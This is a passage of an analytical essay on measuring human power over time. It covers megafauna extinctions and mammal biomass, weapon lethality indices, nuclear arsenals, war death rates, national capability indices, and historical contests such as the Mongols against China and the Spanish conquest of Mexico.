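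If they are right, wild land mammals have lost about 97 per cent of their weight instead of about 80 per cent. The total weight of land mammals, including people and livestock, would have grown only about 1.6-fold since then, instead of ninefold since 100,000 years ago. Their calculation is open to the objection that Greenspoon's team made to Santini, because many of the densities come from parks and grasslands known for their large herds. The methane study doesn't have this weakness, but animals are only one source of methane, so estimating their weight from it requires other assumptions.

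### Did hunters kill the large mammals?

By any of these estimates, much of the loss on land came before farming. Half of all mammal species heavier than 44 kilograms died out between about 50,000 and 3,000 years ago, according to *Megafauna biomass tradeoff as a driver of Quaternary and future extinctions* (Barnosky 2008). The largest species fared worst, with only 11 of the 57 species of plant-eater that weighed a tonne or more surviving, according to the review *The late-Quaternary megafauna extinctions*. No other extinction in the past 66 million years was so heavily biased towards large animals.

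Researchers have argued about the cause of the large-animal extinctions since Darwin's time. Lister (2011), in *Fifty Thousand Years of Extinction*, credits Paul Martin with starting the modern debate in the 1960s by proposing that prehistoric people hunted the animals to extinction. Others blame the changing climate, which altered the plants that large animals ate.

A few hunters could have driven large mammals to extinction because these animals breed slowly. If a population of 100,000 mammoths could grow by at most 3 per cent a year and people killed 4 per cent of them each year, it would shrink by 1 per cent annually and disappear in about 1,150 years. No hunter would have noticed much change within a lifetime. Rabbits can replace such losses in a season, so hunting also explains why large species suffered most.

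Sandom, Faurby and colleagues (2014), in *Global late Quaternary megafauna extinctions linked to humans, not climate change*, compared extinctions country by country and found that their severity closely followed the history of human settlement. The DNA of surviving species also holds traces of how large their ancestral populations were. *Worldwide Late Pleistocene and Early Holocene population declines in extant megafauna* examines 139 such species and finds that 91 per cent declined. The declines became widespread on every landmass between 76,000 and 32,000 years ago, which fits the spread of *Homo sapiens* better than changes in climate. The study estimates that large mammals lost 92 to 95 per cent of their biomass over the past 50,000 years.

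Barnosky estimated that the growth in human biomass largely matched the loss of other large animals until about 12,000 years ago. But five million people weighed only a quarter of a million tonnes, so the match could hold only if the biomass of other large animals had fallen very little by then.

*Quantitative global analysis of the role of climate and people* (2012) compares the timing of extinctions on five landmasses with the climate and the arrival of people, and finds that models with both causes fit best. The review finds little support for a major influence of climate, but its lead author, Jens-Christian Svenning, also worked on the country-by-country study, so the two are not independent. People were probably the main cause worldwide, and the climate may have wiped out some populations that hunters had already reduced.

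If so, people with stone tools had great power over other large animals before the Holocene began, even though together they weighed about 0.3 per cent as much as the mammals around them and captured little more energy than they needed to eat and keep warm. Any series that starts in 10,000 BCE therefore misses one of the largest changes in the balance between people and other species.

Foragers had little control over the outcome, however. They could kill mammoths but could not breed more, and hunters in one valley could not have stopped hunters in the next from killing the last herd. Industrial whalers killed animals far faster. The biomass of marine mammals has fallen by about 90 million tonnes since 1850, three times the loss that Our World in Data's series shows for land mammals between 100,000 and 10,000 years ago. Governments then agreed to stop most whaling, which no group of foragers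 could have arranged across an ocean.

### Human-made things and movement

People have changed far more matter than is in their own bodies and herds. Greenspoon and Krieger's team cite a 2020 study in which Emily Elhacham and colleagues found that human-made things now outweigh all living things. In Bar-On's census, living things contain about 550 billion tonnes of carbon, or about 1.1 trillion tonnes of dry mass, which is about 140 tonnes for every person alive. Like energy capture, the mass of human-made things reflects the scale of what people build, but a tonne of gravel under a road counts the same as a tonne of computer chips.

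In *Human biomass movement exceeds the biomass movement of all land animals combined*, Rosenberg, Wiedenhofer and colleagues (2025) multiplied the biomass of each group by the distance it travels in a year. Ten people weighing 50 kilograms each who travel 100 kilometres account for 50 tonne-kilometres. Human movement totals about 4,000 billion tonne-kilometres a year, counting people's bodies but not their vehicles. That is over 40 times the combined estimate for wild land mammals, birds, insects and other land arthropods. Human walking alone accounts for 600 billion, about six times the estimate for these wild animals, though the upper bound of their estimate is slightly higher than the estimate for walking.

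Human movement, measured as body mass times distance travelled, has grown about 40-fold since 1850. Human biomass grew about sevenfold, so the average person now travels nearly six times as far. This metric is a poor measure of power, though Ron Milo, whose laboratory led the work, says it reveals "the true balance of power on Earth". Marine animals still move about 30,000 billion tonne-kilometres a year, over seven times as much as people, and most of that is fish swimming around the open ocean.

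### The trouble with cattle

Biomass faces a similar objection. Cattle weigh more than people and about seven times as much as all wild mammals, yet they control nothing. Their biomass is so large partly because people clear forests to give them pasture and shoot the wolves that would eat them, and the weights alone do not show this.

Like cattle, Antarctic krill and termites are such cases. They each contain about 50 million tonnes of carbon, compared with 60 million for people. A comparison by weight can also leave out real threats. HIV and the virus that causes Covid-19 both crossed from wild mammals to people and killed millions, although viruses weigh almost nothing compared with their hosts.

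A defender of the measure can reply that it reflects human control over which animals live. Farmers choose which cattle to breed, what the cattle eat and when they die, so the weight of cattle is evidence of human power. Greenspoon and Krieger's team similarly say that the ratio of domesticated to wild mammals shows how actively people shape the numbers of other mammals, but they caution that biomass does not directly measure human pressure on wildlife.

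The reply explains why livestock belong on the human side of the ratio, but researchers put cattle there because they already know who owns them, not because of what the animals weigh. Classification is harder where human control is less clear. The 2023 census leaves house mice and two species of rat out of the wild total because they thrive around people, even though people try hard to kill them. It counts feral dogs with pets and feral pigs as wild boar.

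The ratio also changes when people make different choices with the same power. If everyone gave up beef and dairy and farmers stopped keeping cattle, people and domesticated mammals would weigh about 680 million tonnes, and their ratio to wild mammals would fall from 18 to 11. People would appear less powerful by this measure, even though they had decided the fate of more than a billion animals. The ratio also falls when governments protect whales, although people are no less powerful.

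To measure who decides what lives, researchers would also need to know whether people could deliberately make each population grow or shrink, how quickly, and whether they could keep it that way. Farmers can do all of this with cattle within a few years. Wildlife managers have helped white-tailed deer in North America recover to about their numbers before European colonisation, and now regularly cull them in some places. Rats breed back after most attempts to get rid of them. People could probably exterminate elephants much more easily than termites, although termites weigh well over 100 times as much in total.

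By this standard, people may have been able to wipe out large mammals before farming began, but they gained the ability to increase the animals' numbers at will mostly during the Holocene. They gained it first for a few species, such as sheep and cattle, and still lack it for many wild ones. The great whales, for example, have only partly recovered since commercial whaling largely stopped about 40 years ago.

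## Destructive capacity: weapons, armies and war deaths

Estimates of the growth in destructive capacity differ more than those for any other kind of power. By Morris's scores, the leading armed forces became about 2,000 times as capable between Roman times and the year 2000. An index developed for the US Army in the 1960s rates a one-megaton nuclear bomb 33 million times as lethal as a sword. Yet a person's chance of dying in war has probably fallen since people lived in small bands and villages.

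### How Morris scored armed forces

Morris defines a society's destructive power as the number of fighters it can field, adjusted for the range and force of their weapons, the speed and strength with which it can deploy them, its defences and its supplies. He also tries to allow for morale and leadership. Governments build armies to fight particular enemies on particular ground, so he considers comparisons of destructive power between distant periods much more abstract than comparisons of energy or city size.

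Morris worked backwards from the 250 points he gave the United States in 2000. A British rifleman in 1900 normally fired 20 to 30 rounds a minute, while an M16 can fire 700 to 950. Artillery is commonly said to have become 20 times as powerful over the century, and anti-tank fire 60 times as powerful after 1918. No country had used an aeroplane in war before 1911. There is no formula for turning such facts into one number, so Morris settled on a 50-fold rise, which he calls "no more than a guesstimate", and gave the West 5 points for 1900.

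He put the growth during the 19th century at about tenfold, which gives 0.50 points for 1800. Smoothbore muskets were then so inaccurate that in one 18th-century exercise, fewer than half of the musketeers hit a target 30 metres wide from 60 metres away. He thinks capacity grew about fourfold between 1500 and 1800, as guns improved and the largest armies in western Europe grew from some 50,000 men to several hundred thousand. That gives 0.13 points for 1500. He suspects that the Ottoman sultan Suleiman, whose army had firearms, had about as much military power as Julius Caesar, so he gives 1 CE a score of 0.12.

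Each score depends on the later ones, so the errors multiply. Morris finds a 100-fold rise in the 20th century just as plausible as a 50-fold one, and says that the 19th-century rise could easily have been 20-fold. He also tries a 20th-century rise of only 25-fold. (In one passage he even calls it twentyfold, though his table uses 50.)

| Assumed rise in Western war-making capacity | Growth factor, 1900 to 2000 | Growth factor, 1800 to 2000 | Growth factor, 1 CE to 2000 |
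|---|---|---|---|
| 25-fold in the 20th century, tenfold in the 19th | 25 | 250 | 1,042 |
| 50-fold and tenfold (Morris's scores) | 50 | 500 | 2,083 |
| 100-fold and tenfold (all earlier scores halved) | 100 | 1,000 | 4,167 |
| 100-fold and 20-fold | 100 | 2,000 | 8,333 |

Halving every war score before 2000 doubles the growth factor but barely changes Morris's total index. It takes 2.5 points off a total of 170.24 in 1900, and 0.06 of a point off 43.30 in 1 CE. Large errors in the war scores therefore matter little when he ranks East and West. They matter much more to anyone who uses the war scores alone to measure the growth of power, because the plausible range since Roman times runs from 10 doublings to 13.

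Morris scores war-making at zero before 3000 BCE because the forces of early societies were too weak to register. He thinks archaeologists have decisively refuted the view that these societies were peaceful. For 3000 BCE he chose a score of 0.01 as a round number. This is the smallest step he uses, so the 25,000-fold rise since then is little more than a result of rounding.

Even modern armed forces with good records are hard to compare. In 2000 the United States spent more than 20 times as much on its forces as China at market exchange rates, or more than nine times as much after allowing for lower Chinese prices. The wargame designer James Dunnigan scored American forces at three times China's strength on land and 19 times at sea, or a little over five times overall if land and sea count equally. Morris gave the United States 20 times China's score. Experts can differ fourfold about two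 forces of the same year, so a comparison of ancient Roman legions with modern forces can't be precise.

Nuclear weapons influence these scores less than one might expect, because Morris is measuring how well a country can fight a war rather than how much it could destroy. Russia had about twice as many warheads as the United States in 2000, but he judged that the United States' better equipment, training and mobility more than made up for the difference.

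### Dupuy's lethality index

Trevor Dupuy, a US Army colonel and military historian, tried to score weapons by their lethality. He directed the Historical Evaluation and Research Organization's *Historical Trends Related to Weapon Lethality* (1964), which covers weapons from the fourth century BCE to the Korean War. According to the Dupuy Institute's *Trevor Dupuy and Historical Trends Related to Weapon Lethality* (2017), the Army commissioned the research to support 45 classified studies of tactical (battlefield) nuclear weapons. Dupuy refined the analysis in *The Evolution of Weapons and Warfare* (1980).

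His theoretical lethality index multiplies six factors:

index = strikes per hour × men hit per strike × chance that a hit disables × range factor × accuracy × reliability.

The range factor is 1 plus the square root of the range in thousands of yards. A longbow with a range of 250 yards has a range factor of 1 + √0.25 = 1.5. Dupuy's team assumed that an archer could shoot 100 arrows an hour, that three hits in ten would disable a man, that 80 per cent of arrows would hit and that the bow would work 95 per cent of the time. The longbow's index is therefore 100 × 1 × 0.3 × 1.5 × 0.8 × 0.95 ≈ 34. For tanks and aircraft, the team also raised the index for speed and the ability to survive hits.

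| Weapon | Theoretical lethality index | Multiple of a sword |
|---|---|---|
| Sword or pike | 20 | 1 |
| Longbow | 34 | 1.7 |
| Arquebus (early handgun) | 10 | 0.5 |
| 18th-century flintlock musket | 47 | 2.4 |
| Mid-19th-century rifle | 154 | 7.7 |
| 18th-century 12-pounder cannon | 3,970 | 199 |
| First World War machine gun | 12,730 | 637 |
| French 75 mm field gun | 340,000 | 17,000 |
| Second World War medium tank | 2,203,000 | 110,000 |
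| 20-kiloton nuclear bomb | 48,550,000 | 2.4 million |
| One-megaton nuclear bomb | 661,500,000 | 33 million |

Handheld weapons improved little for more than two thousand years. Early handguns were worse than swords by this index, but Morris explains that armies adopted them anyway because a musketeer needed far less skill than an archer. A ruler could therefore arm more men quickly, an advantage that the index for a single weapon does not measure.

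The enormous scores for artillery and bombs depend on how densely their targets are packed. To compare all weapons on equal terms, Dupuy's team assumed a mass of soldiers, each taking up four square feet. A French 75 mm shell affects about 2,700 square feet, so it counts as hitting 675 men. If each man had 400 square feet, the shell would hit about seven, and the gun's index would fall a hundredfold while a rifle's stayed the same. At the assumed density, the one-megaton bomb would disable 661.5 million people, about a fifth of everyone alive in 1964 and far more than any enemy could gather in one place.

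*On Lethality*, an Army War College account, reports that Dupuy came to define lethality as "the inherent capability of a given weapon" to kill people or disable equipment. Lethality in this sense is theoretical, and weapons fall short of it in combat because soldiers move to avoid being hit.

### Why deadlier weapons did not make battles deadlier

Armies spread out as weapons improved. The Historical Evaluation and Research Organization compared typical forces of 100,000 men in four wars. It added up the lethality of all the weapons in each force and estimated how much ground the force covered.

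| War | Combined lethality index (millions) | Area occupied (square miles) | Index per square mile (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Napoleonic Wars | 5.5 | 8.05 | 0.68 |
| American Civil War | 14.3 | 10.3 | 1.39 |
| First World War | 232.8 | 140 | 1.66 |
| Second World War | 1,280.5 | 1,727 | 0.74 |

Between Napoleon's time and the Second World War, the combined lethality of such a force rose 233-fold and the area it occupied rose 215-fold, so lethality per square mile rose only about 9 per cent. It was much higher in the two wars in between, when generals had new rifles or machine guns but had not yet learned to spread their men out enough. Dupuy's team concluded that a force should occupy at least as many square miles as its index in millions, while staying close enough for reserves to reach any part of it within about four hours.

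Dupuy later divided each weapon's theoretical index by a factor for how widely troops of its period spread out. For example, the French 75 mm gun is 86 times as lethal as the 18th-century cannon in theory, but only about five times as lethal after adjusting for troops being spread over 17 times as much area, based on the figures in the table.

The Dupuy Institute's *Trevor Dupuy and Technological Determinism in Digital Age Warfare* (2018) reports Dupuy's finding that average daily casualty rates in battle have fallen since 1600, with notable exceptions in the 19th century. Weapons became vastly more lethal over the same period. Dupuy thought casualty rates still fell mainly because people changed how they fought.

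Daily casualty rates can make modern war look milder than it was, because battles got longer. An army that loses a fifth of its men in a one-day battle has a much higher daily rate than one that loses 1 per cent a day for two months, but the second army ends up with about 45 per cent of its men dead, wounded or missing. The rates also cover only soldiers in battle, not the civilians whom bombers and sieges kill. Dupuy's finding is good evidence that tactics can offset better weapons, but it doesn't show that wars became less destructive.

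The usefulness of a new weapon also depended on tactics. Dupuy's team estimated that armies took about 20 years after introducing a weapon to learn how to use it well with everything else they had. In his later book, he named only six systems in which weapons and tactics matched so well that an army could win decisively with small losses, from Alexander the Great's to the German blitzkrieg of about 1940. This suggests that part of any growth in destructive capacity comes from organization, as Morris also assumes.

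Dupuy thought that strategic nuclear weapons were the only weapons that had changed the balance of power by themselves. The 1964 report also rejects the comforting comparison with the crossbow, which a medieval pope banned as inhuman but which soldiers learned to live with. It points out that no law of history guarantees that people will find a way to cope with every new weapon.

The dispersion rule illustrates the difficulty. If a Second World War force of 100,000 men also had a hundred 20-kiloton bombs, its index would rise to about 6,100 million. It would then need some 6,100 square miles, an area larger than Connecticut, with only 16 soldiers in each square mile. The report warns that troops spread so thinly might be relatively ineffective, and leaves open whether armies could fight a sustained tactical nuclear war.

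### What drove military technology before industry

Critics have called scores like Morris's too subjective. *Rise of the war machines* (Turchin, Hoyer and colleagues, 2021) used a method with less room for judgement. It drew on Seshat, a databank of past societies, to cover 373 societies in 35 regions from the Neolithic to the Industrial Revolution. Researchers recorded which of 46 military technologies each society used. The team combined these records into scores for metals, projectiles, hand-held weapons, armour, animals and fortifications, and then into one overall score.

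To find out what drove the score up, they tested which conditions in one century predicted a region's military technology in the next. The existing level of technology was by far the strongest predictor, as expected, since armies keep most of what they already have. Iron-working and cavalry, world population, closeness to the Silk Routes and having a language similar to those of well-armed societies also predicted higher scores. Farm yields had a weaker effect that did not hold up in every check.

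The size of a society and the sophistication of its government had no detectable effect on its military technology. Empires had good weapons, but so did their smaller neighbours, since a state that failed to copy a rival's cavalry might not survive. This fits the team's later finding that military technology helps predict the growth of states. Together, the results suggest that better weapons contributed to the growth of states more than the reverse.

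World population is a weaker explanation than its place among the predictors implies, because it is the same for every region at a given date, and anything else that grew worldwide over the centuries could produce a similar result. The Silk Routes also ran through regions that were already rich and well armed, so it is hard to tell whether contact improved their weapons. Turchin and colleagues say that their method cannot prove causation.

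Their score also measures variety better than damage. A society gets the same credit for a technology whether it equips 500 soldiers or 500,000, and the data stop before machine guns. The study best shows how widely weapons spread. By about 2500 BCE some regions already shared ten or more military technologies, and the number of such regions kept growing. Much of the gain was therefore in absolute rather than relative power.

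### Nuclear yields and arsenals

Explosive yield is a less arbitrary measure. It expresses the energy of a blast as the weight of TNT that would release the same amount. According to Morris, the US Eighth Air Force dropped 700,000 tons of explosive on Germany in three years of the Second World War. In October 1961 the Soviet Union tested a single bomb with a yield of 50 to 57 million tons, 71 to 81 times as much. By the 1970s the Soviet Union had deployed 255 missiles of a type that could carry a warhead with a yield of 25 million tons.

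Yield exaggerates how much a large bomb destroys. The distance at which a blast has a given strength grows only with the cube root of the yield, so the area grows as

area ∝ yield^(2/3).

A bomb of 50 million tons therefore damages about as much ground as 136,000 one-ton bombs would if they were perfectly spaced. The Eighth Air Force's 700,000 tons, dropped as one-ton bombs with the same ideal spacing, would have damaged about five times as much ground as the Soviet bomb. Dupuy's scores show the same effect. His one-megaton bomb has 50 times the yield of his 20-kiloton bomb but only 14 times the lethality.

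The biggest change was in the time and effort that such destruction required. At its average rate of about 640 tons a day, the Eighth Air Force would have needed seven months and thousands of aircraft and crews to drop 136,000 tons. The Soviet air force did the same damage in an instant with one aeroplane. This comparison covers only blast, so it understates the harm from nuclear weapons, which also cause fire and radioactive fallout.

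The world's stock of nuclear warheads fell by 83 per cent, or about 2.5 halvings, between its peak in 1986 and January 2025. The Federation of American Scientists estimates the peak at about 70,300 warheads. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute put the January 2025 stock at 12,241, of which about 9,600 were in military stockpiles and most of the rest were awaiting dismantlement.

Arms treaties and the end of the Cold War account for much of the fall, and the countries that dismantled warheads still know how to build them. Better guidance also made the largest bombs unnecessary, because a missile that lands half as far from its target can deliver the same blast at the target with an eighth of the yield. Total yield can therefore fall without reducing what a country can destroy, so it would be odd to conclude that people became less than a fifth as powerful.

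There is also a limit to how much a country can destroy. If it can already destroy every large city in a rival's territory, doubling its arsenal doesn't double the harm it can threaten. It may still want more warheads in case an enemy destroys some first, but the extra ones protect its existing capacity rather than add to it.

### Deaths in war

Steven Pinker argued in *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011) that violence has declined over most of human history. Estimates he collected for 27 societies without states average about 524 war deaths per 100,000 people a year. He put the rate for the whole world in the 20th century at about 60, even counting deaths from genocides and famines that governments caused. Total deaths were far higher in the 20th century because the population was much larger.

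The estimates for societies without states are the least reliable. In a village of 200, one death in a raid amounts to 500 per 100,000 for that year, so the rate depends heavily on which years and villages researchers studied. The anthropologist Brian Ferguson objected that Pinker's archaeological examples over-represent unusually violent places. Anthropologists also often recorded wars among groups that had already met colonists, whose weapons and trade may have made the fighting worse.

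Other critics doubt that the peace among the great powers since 1945 shows a lasting change. Very large wars are rare, and a few of them cause most of the deaths, so several quiet decades can occur by chance. In 2018 the computer scientist Aaron Clauset calculated that the relative peace would have to last about another century before it clearly stood out from the historical pattern of wars between states.

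In *Population is the main driver of war group size and conflict casualties* (2017), Rahul Oka and colleagues proposed another explanation for the falling rates. They found that larger populations have larger armies, but that those armies make up a smaller share of the population. If army size rose with the three-quarters power of population, for illustration, a society with 10,000 times as many people would field an army only 1,000 times as large, so the share of its people who fought would be one-tenth as large, even if they were just as warlike. Deaths in war as a share of population also fell as populations grew, while casualties as a share of those who fought rose.

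Oka and colleagues found that, after adjusting for population size, small-scale societies and modern states at war did not differ significantly in how many people they sent to fight or how many of those became casualties. This weakens the claim that states made people more peaceful. The fall in an individual's risk of dying in war still made people safer, whatever caused it.

Neither side's figures measure destructive capacity, because they count only actual deaths. The death rate can be low even when the risk is high. Suppose, for illustration, that each year there was a 1 per cent chance of a nuclear war that would kill a billion people. The expected toll would be 10 million deaths a year, or about 120 per 100,000 people today. That is twice Pinker's rate for the 20th century, although in most decades nobody would die in such a war.

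### Destruction and control

No government has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, which raises the question of whether weapons that nobody dares to fire count as power. A country that destroyed a rival would probably suffer retaliation and might lose its own cities. If its leaders would never accept that, the missiles do not seem to give them any real capacity to destroy a rival.

The economist Thomas Schelling gave the standard reply in *Arms and Influence* (1966), where he wrote that "the power to hurt is bargaining power". A threat works best when the person making it never has to carry it out. If a state decides not to invade its neighbour because it fears a nuclear response, the neighbour has used its weapons without launching them.

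The argument that nuclear weapons are useful because they deter attack is right in principle but hard to test. When no attack comes, deterrence may be the reason, but so may trade or memories of the last war. The argument also applies better to some aims than to others, because a threat to retaliate against an invasion is easier to believe than a threat to destroy a city over a fishing dispute. The political scientists Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann (2017) examined attempts to force other countries to give something up, and concluded that nuclear weapons made these attempts no more likely to succeed. Other scholars dispute this, but the case that nuclear weapons help prevent action is stronger than the case that they help compel it.

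Controlling a place takes much more than being able to destroy it. A bomb can destroy a port in a second, but an occupying army that wants to keep the port working needs dockers, police, fuel and at least some cooperation from the people who live there. Morris's scores come closer to measuring control than Dupuy's because they include supply, mobility and organization, but they are still a poor guide to whether an army could govern the people it defeated.

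Several governments may each be able to destroy the same city, but they can't all govern it. When one builds more missiles, the others can do the same, until all of them can do more damage and none can safely give the others orders. Adding up the world's arsenals therefore gives an estimate of how much people could destroy, but not of how much anyone controls, because many of the weapons exist to stop others from using theirs.

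## Do the measures predict who wins?

If a measure captures power over other people, the side that scores higher should usually win a war. In wars between very unequal sides over the past two centuries, the side with more people and soldiers won about 70 per cent of the time. Measures of weapons and military skill predict the winners of three famous older contests better than energy or city size does, but historians judge military skill partly by who won.

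### Indices of national capability

Political scientists who study war have long relied on the Composite Index of National Capability, or CINC. *Multi and Double Variable Evaluations for Measuring State Capability* (2024) traces it to data that J. David Singer, Stuart Bremer and John Stuckey introduced in the early 1970s. The index uses six quantities: total population, urban population, iron and steel production, energy consumption, military personnel and military spending. Researchers find a country's share of the world total for each and average the six shares. A country with 20 per cent of the world's people and soldiers but 5 per cent of everything else would score

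(20 + 20 + 5 + 5 + 5 + 5) ÷ 6 = 10 per cent.

The CINC scores for each year add up to 100 per cent, so they can be used to compare rivals but not to tell whether people as a whole became more powerful.

CINC is also poor at predicting who wins. In *Prediction, Proxies, and Power* (2019), Robert Carroll and Brenton Kenkel found that comparing two countries' CINC scores predicted the outcomes of their military disputes barely better than random guessing. Machine-learning models that used the same underlying data did about ten times better, so much of the problem is how CINC combines its six quantities. But most of these disputes are minor and end without a winner, which makes them harder to predict than wars.

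The political scientist Michael Beckley thinks indices like CINC overrate poor countries with large populations. China has scored higher than the United States on CINC since the 1990s, when the average American still produced many times as much as the average Chinese person. Beckley's *The Power of Nations* (2018) argues that a country's power depends on what remains after it has fed, policed and protected its own people. He estimates this by multiplying a country's output by its output per head. Suppose two countries each produce $100 billion a year, one with 100 million people and the other with 10 million. The smaller country scores ten times as high on Beckley's measure because it produces $10,000 per head instead of $1,000.

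Beckley found that his measure predicted the results of great-power wars and disputes over the past 200 years more accurately than total output or CINC. His earlier research also suggested that wealth per person was important. According to The Wilson Quarterly (2010), he found that democracy and Western culture did not explain differences in military power between countries with the same output per head. He regards the American defeat in Vietnam, an obvious counterexample, as an exception.

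More complicated formulas may add little. The American Interest's *What Is Power* (2009) reports that they almost always rank countries in the same order as a single variable such as output, military spending or energy consumption. This partly supports using energy to compare modern states, but the finding is about national totals, while Morris's series measures energy per person.

### Wars that the weaker side won

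Arreguín-Toft (2001), in *How the Weak Win Wars*, studied 197 unequal wars that began between 1809 and 1994. He measured each side's power by multiplying its population by the size of its armed forces. He then halved the stronger side's figure, because strong states usually have commitments elsewhere, and kept the war only if that side was still at least five times as powerful. For the United States and North Vietnam in 1965, the ratio is

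(194 million × 2.5 million ÷ 2) ÷ (19 million × 256,000) ≈ 50.

A country can meet the threshold of five with less than a fivefold advantage in people and soldiers. Having 3.2 times as many of each as its enemy is enough, since 3.2 × 3.2 is about 10 and half of that is 5.

The weaker side won nearly 30 per cent of the wars in Arreguín-Toft's list, and its share of victories grew over time. The table groups the wars by start date and omits one with no recorded result.

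| War began | Wars | Stronger side failed to win | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1800–1849 | 32 | 4 | 13% |
| 1850–1899 | 78 | 15 | 19% |
| 1900–1949 | 42 | 15 | 36% |
| 1950–1998 | 44 | 23 | 52% |

These figures overstate how often the weaker side won, because Arreguín-Toft counts stalemates, such as the Korean War, and unfinished wars as losses for the stronger side.

Arreguín-Toft explains the weaker side's victories by strategy. A direct strategy aims to defeat the enemy's armed forces, while an indirect one aims to break the enemy's will to fight. Guerrillas, for instance, avoid pitched battles and try to make the war long and costly. A strong state can use an indirect strategy too, by attacking civilians. When both sides used the same kind of strategy, the stronger side won 76 per cent of the time. When they used different kinds, the weaker side won 63 per cent of the time, and the wars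 lasted 4.9 years on average instead of 2.7. He argues that delay hurts the stronger side because its public and leaders expect a quick victory.

Strategy explains only a small part of the trend, however. The share of wars in which the two sides used different kinds rose from 5.9 per cent in the first period to 22.2 per cent in the last. Given his win rates, this would have raised the weaker side's share of victories by about

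(22.2% − 5.9%) × (0.63 − 0.24) ≈ 6 percentage points,

but the share in the table rose by about 40 points. Other possible causes include the growth of nationalism, the spread of modern rifles, and the declining willingness of European governments to pay for colonies after 1945.

Some upsets reflect the way he measured power. China had far more people and soldiers than its opponents in its wars of 1856–60 with Britain and France, 1884–85 with France and 1894–95 with Japan. He lists all three as failures for the stronger side, though China's opponents were better armed and did not win by guerrilla warfare. A measure that included weapons would probably have predicted at least some of these results.

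Wars are also an unrepresentative sample of contests, because a government that expects to lose badly often gives in without fighting. In 1854 Japan agreed to open two ports after an American fleet arrived, so there was no war to count. Arreguín-Toft's definition of a war also requires an average of 1,000 battle deaths a year, which excludes some quick conquests. Power therefore probably decides more contests than the 70 per cent figure suggests.

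### Steppe nomads against imperial China

The herders of the Asian steppe had no large cities and little writing, and Morris thinks they also captured fairly little energy. Yet before gunpowder, only the most efficient farming empires could beat them in battle. He calls this the nomad anomaly. Chinese armies were stronger under the Han dynasty between about 100 BCE and 100 CE, and again under the Tang in the seventh century. For much of the remaining time before 1500, nomads could muster more military power than any farming state.

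The widest mismatch was in the 13th century. There were perhaps a million Mongols, while northern and southern China together had more than 100 million people. The Mongols nevertheless conquered the Jin dynasty in the north by 1234 and the Song dynasty in the south by 1279. Measures of energy and organization would both have predicted a Chinese victory by a wide margin.

Morris's war-making scores put the Mongols only slightly ahead of Song China. He gives the Song 0.09 points in 1200 and suggests a Mongol peak printed as 1.3. This is almost certainly a slip for 0.13, because he describes it as about twice the level of the earlier Xiongnu nomads and a match for the Ottomans of 1500. The Mongol score would then be about 1.4 times the Song score.

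The Mongols' victories are weak evidence that Morris's war-making scores can predict winners. He estimated the scores partly from the record of who beat whom, so they already reflect some of the outcomes they are supposed to predict. He also puts the uncertainty in his steppe scores at 30 to 40 per cent, about as large as the Mongols' advantage in score.

Nomads fought well partly because herding and hunting had taught most men to ride and shoot. They could also choose when to fight, since a Chinese army of foot soldiers could rarely catch them. But horsemen alone could not take the walled cities of southern China, so the Mongols recruited Chinese soldiers and sailors and brought in engineers from the Middle East to build siege machines. By the end of their war against the Song, they were using much of China's wealth to fight it.

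China's larger economy became a greater military advantage once armies had good guns, because making them required metal, fuel and skilled workers. In 1696 the Qing emperor Kangxi took 235 heavy cannon and 104 light ones on a campaign against the Zunghar nomads. Morris dates real Chinese mastery of the steppe to after 1700.

### The Spanish conquest of Mexico and Peru

Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 soldiers, and his army took the Aztec capital, Tenochtitlan, in 1521. In 1532 Francisco Pizarro captured the Inca emperor Atahualpa with 168 men. The Spaniards would have ranked higher on weapons, because they had steel swords and armour, horses, guns and ocean-going ships. They would also have ranked higher on energy per person, because Mexico had no working animals larger than a dog and Peru had only llamas, which cannot pull a plough or carry a rider. The Aztecs would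 have ranked higher on city size, because Tenochtitlan may have had 200,000 people, more than any city in Spain.

These comparisons count all of Spain as the attacker, though most Spaniards had no part in the conquest. Comparing only Cortés's expedition with its enemy gives a very different result. Even if a resident of Tenochtitlan captured only half as much energy as a Spaniard, the city captured about 200 times as much as Cortés's 500 soldiers. No plausible advantage in swords or armour makes up for that difference, and the Spaniards won with the help of allies.

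Cortés had help from tens of thousands of local soldiers, especially from Tlaxcala, a state the Aztecs had been fighting for decades. By one estimate, they made up 98 per cent of his army. Smallpox reached Tenochtitlan in 1520 and killed a large part of the population, including the new emperor. In Peru, an epidemic had probably killed the previous emperor a few years before Pizarro arrived, and Atahualpa had just defeated his brother in a civil war over the succession. Many on the losing side joined the Spaniards, as did peoples the Incas had recently conquered.

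Historians can't say exactly how much each advantage contributed. Gardiner points out in *The Aztec Empire* that Spanish writers presented the invasion as a just war and belittled the people they conquered to excuse their own brutality. These writers had little reason to give their allies full credit.

### Britain against China, 1839–42

Britain went to war after Chinese officials destroyed British merchants' opium, and won with fewer than 20,000 soldiers and sailors. The Qing dynasty nominally had some 850,000 soldiers in 1800. British steamships could tow warships up rivers against the wind and current. In July 1842 British forces captured Zhenjiang, where the Grand Canal meets the Yangzi, and blocked the route that carried grain to Beijing. The Qing government made peace the next month.

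In 1800, Britain captured only 6 per cent more energy per person than the Yangzi delta, a lead too small to mean much. If Western energy capture grew steadily over the century and China's stayed level, the lead had reached about 50 per cent by 1840. But China had around 15 times as many people as Britain, so even if the average Chinese person captured only half as much energy as someone in the Yangzi delta, China still captured about five times as much in total.

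Beckley's measure does better than total energy, but on Angus Maddison's figures it still doesn't favour Britain. In 1850 China's output was about four times Britain's, and Britain's output per head was about four times China's, so the two countries score about the same. In 1820 China's score was about twice Britain's. A measure based on economic output can miss a large difference in how well two governments turn that output into ships and guns.

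Morris scores the West at 0.50 for war-making in 1800 and the East at 0.12, a lead of about four to one. With steady Western growth and no change in China, the lead would have been about ten to one by 1840. Morris again used evidence from the war itself, in this case the First Opium War, citing a British officer who wrote that the Chinese forces looked like pictures from a 14th-century chronicle. If that were literally true, China would score about 0.11 in 1840, but Morris suspects the officer exaggerated.

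Britain also wanted much less than the Mongols had wanted. It demanded money, Hong Kong and the opening of five ports, which the emperor could grant and still rule China. A lead of ten to one was enough to force those concessions, but the war did not test whether Britain could have governed about 400 million people.

### How the measures compare

The table shows which side each measure favours, with rough ratios where the evidence allows them.

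| Contest | Energy per person | Total energy | Largest city | Weapons and war-making | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mongols and China, 13th century | China | China, by a wide margin | China | Mongols, 1.4 to 1 | Mongols |
| Spain and the Aztecs, 1519–21 | Spain | Unclear; the Aztecs against Cortés's expedition alone | Aztecs | Spain | Spain and its allies |
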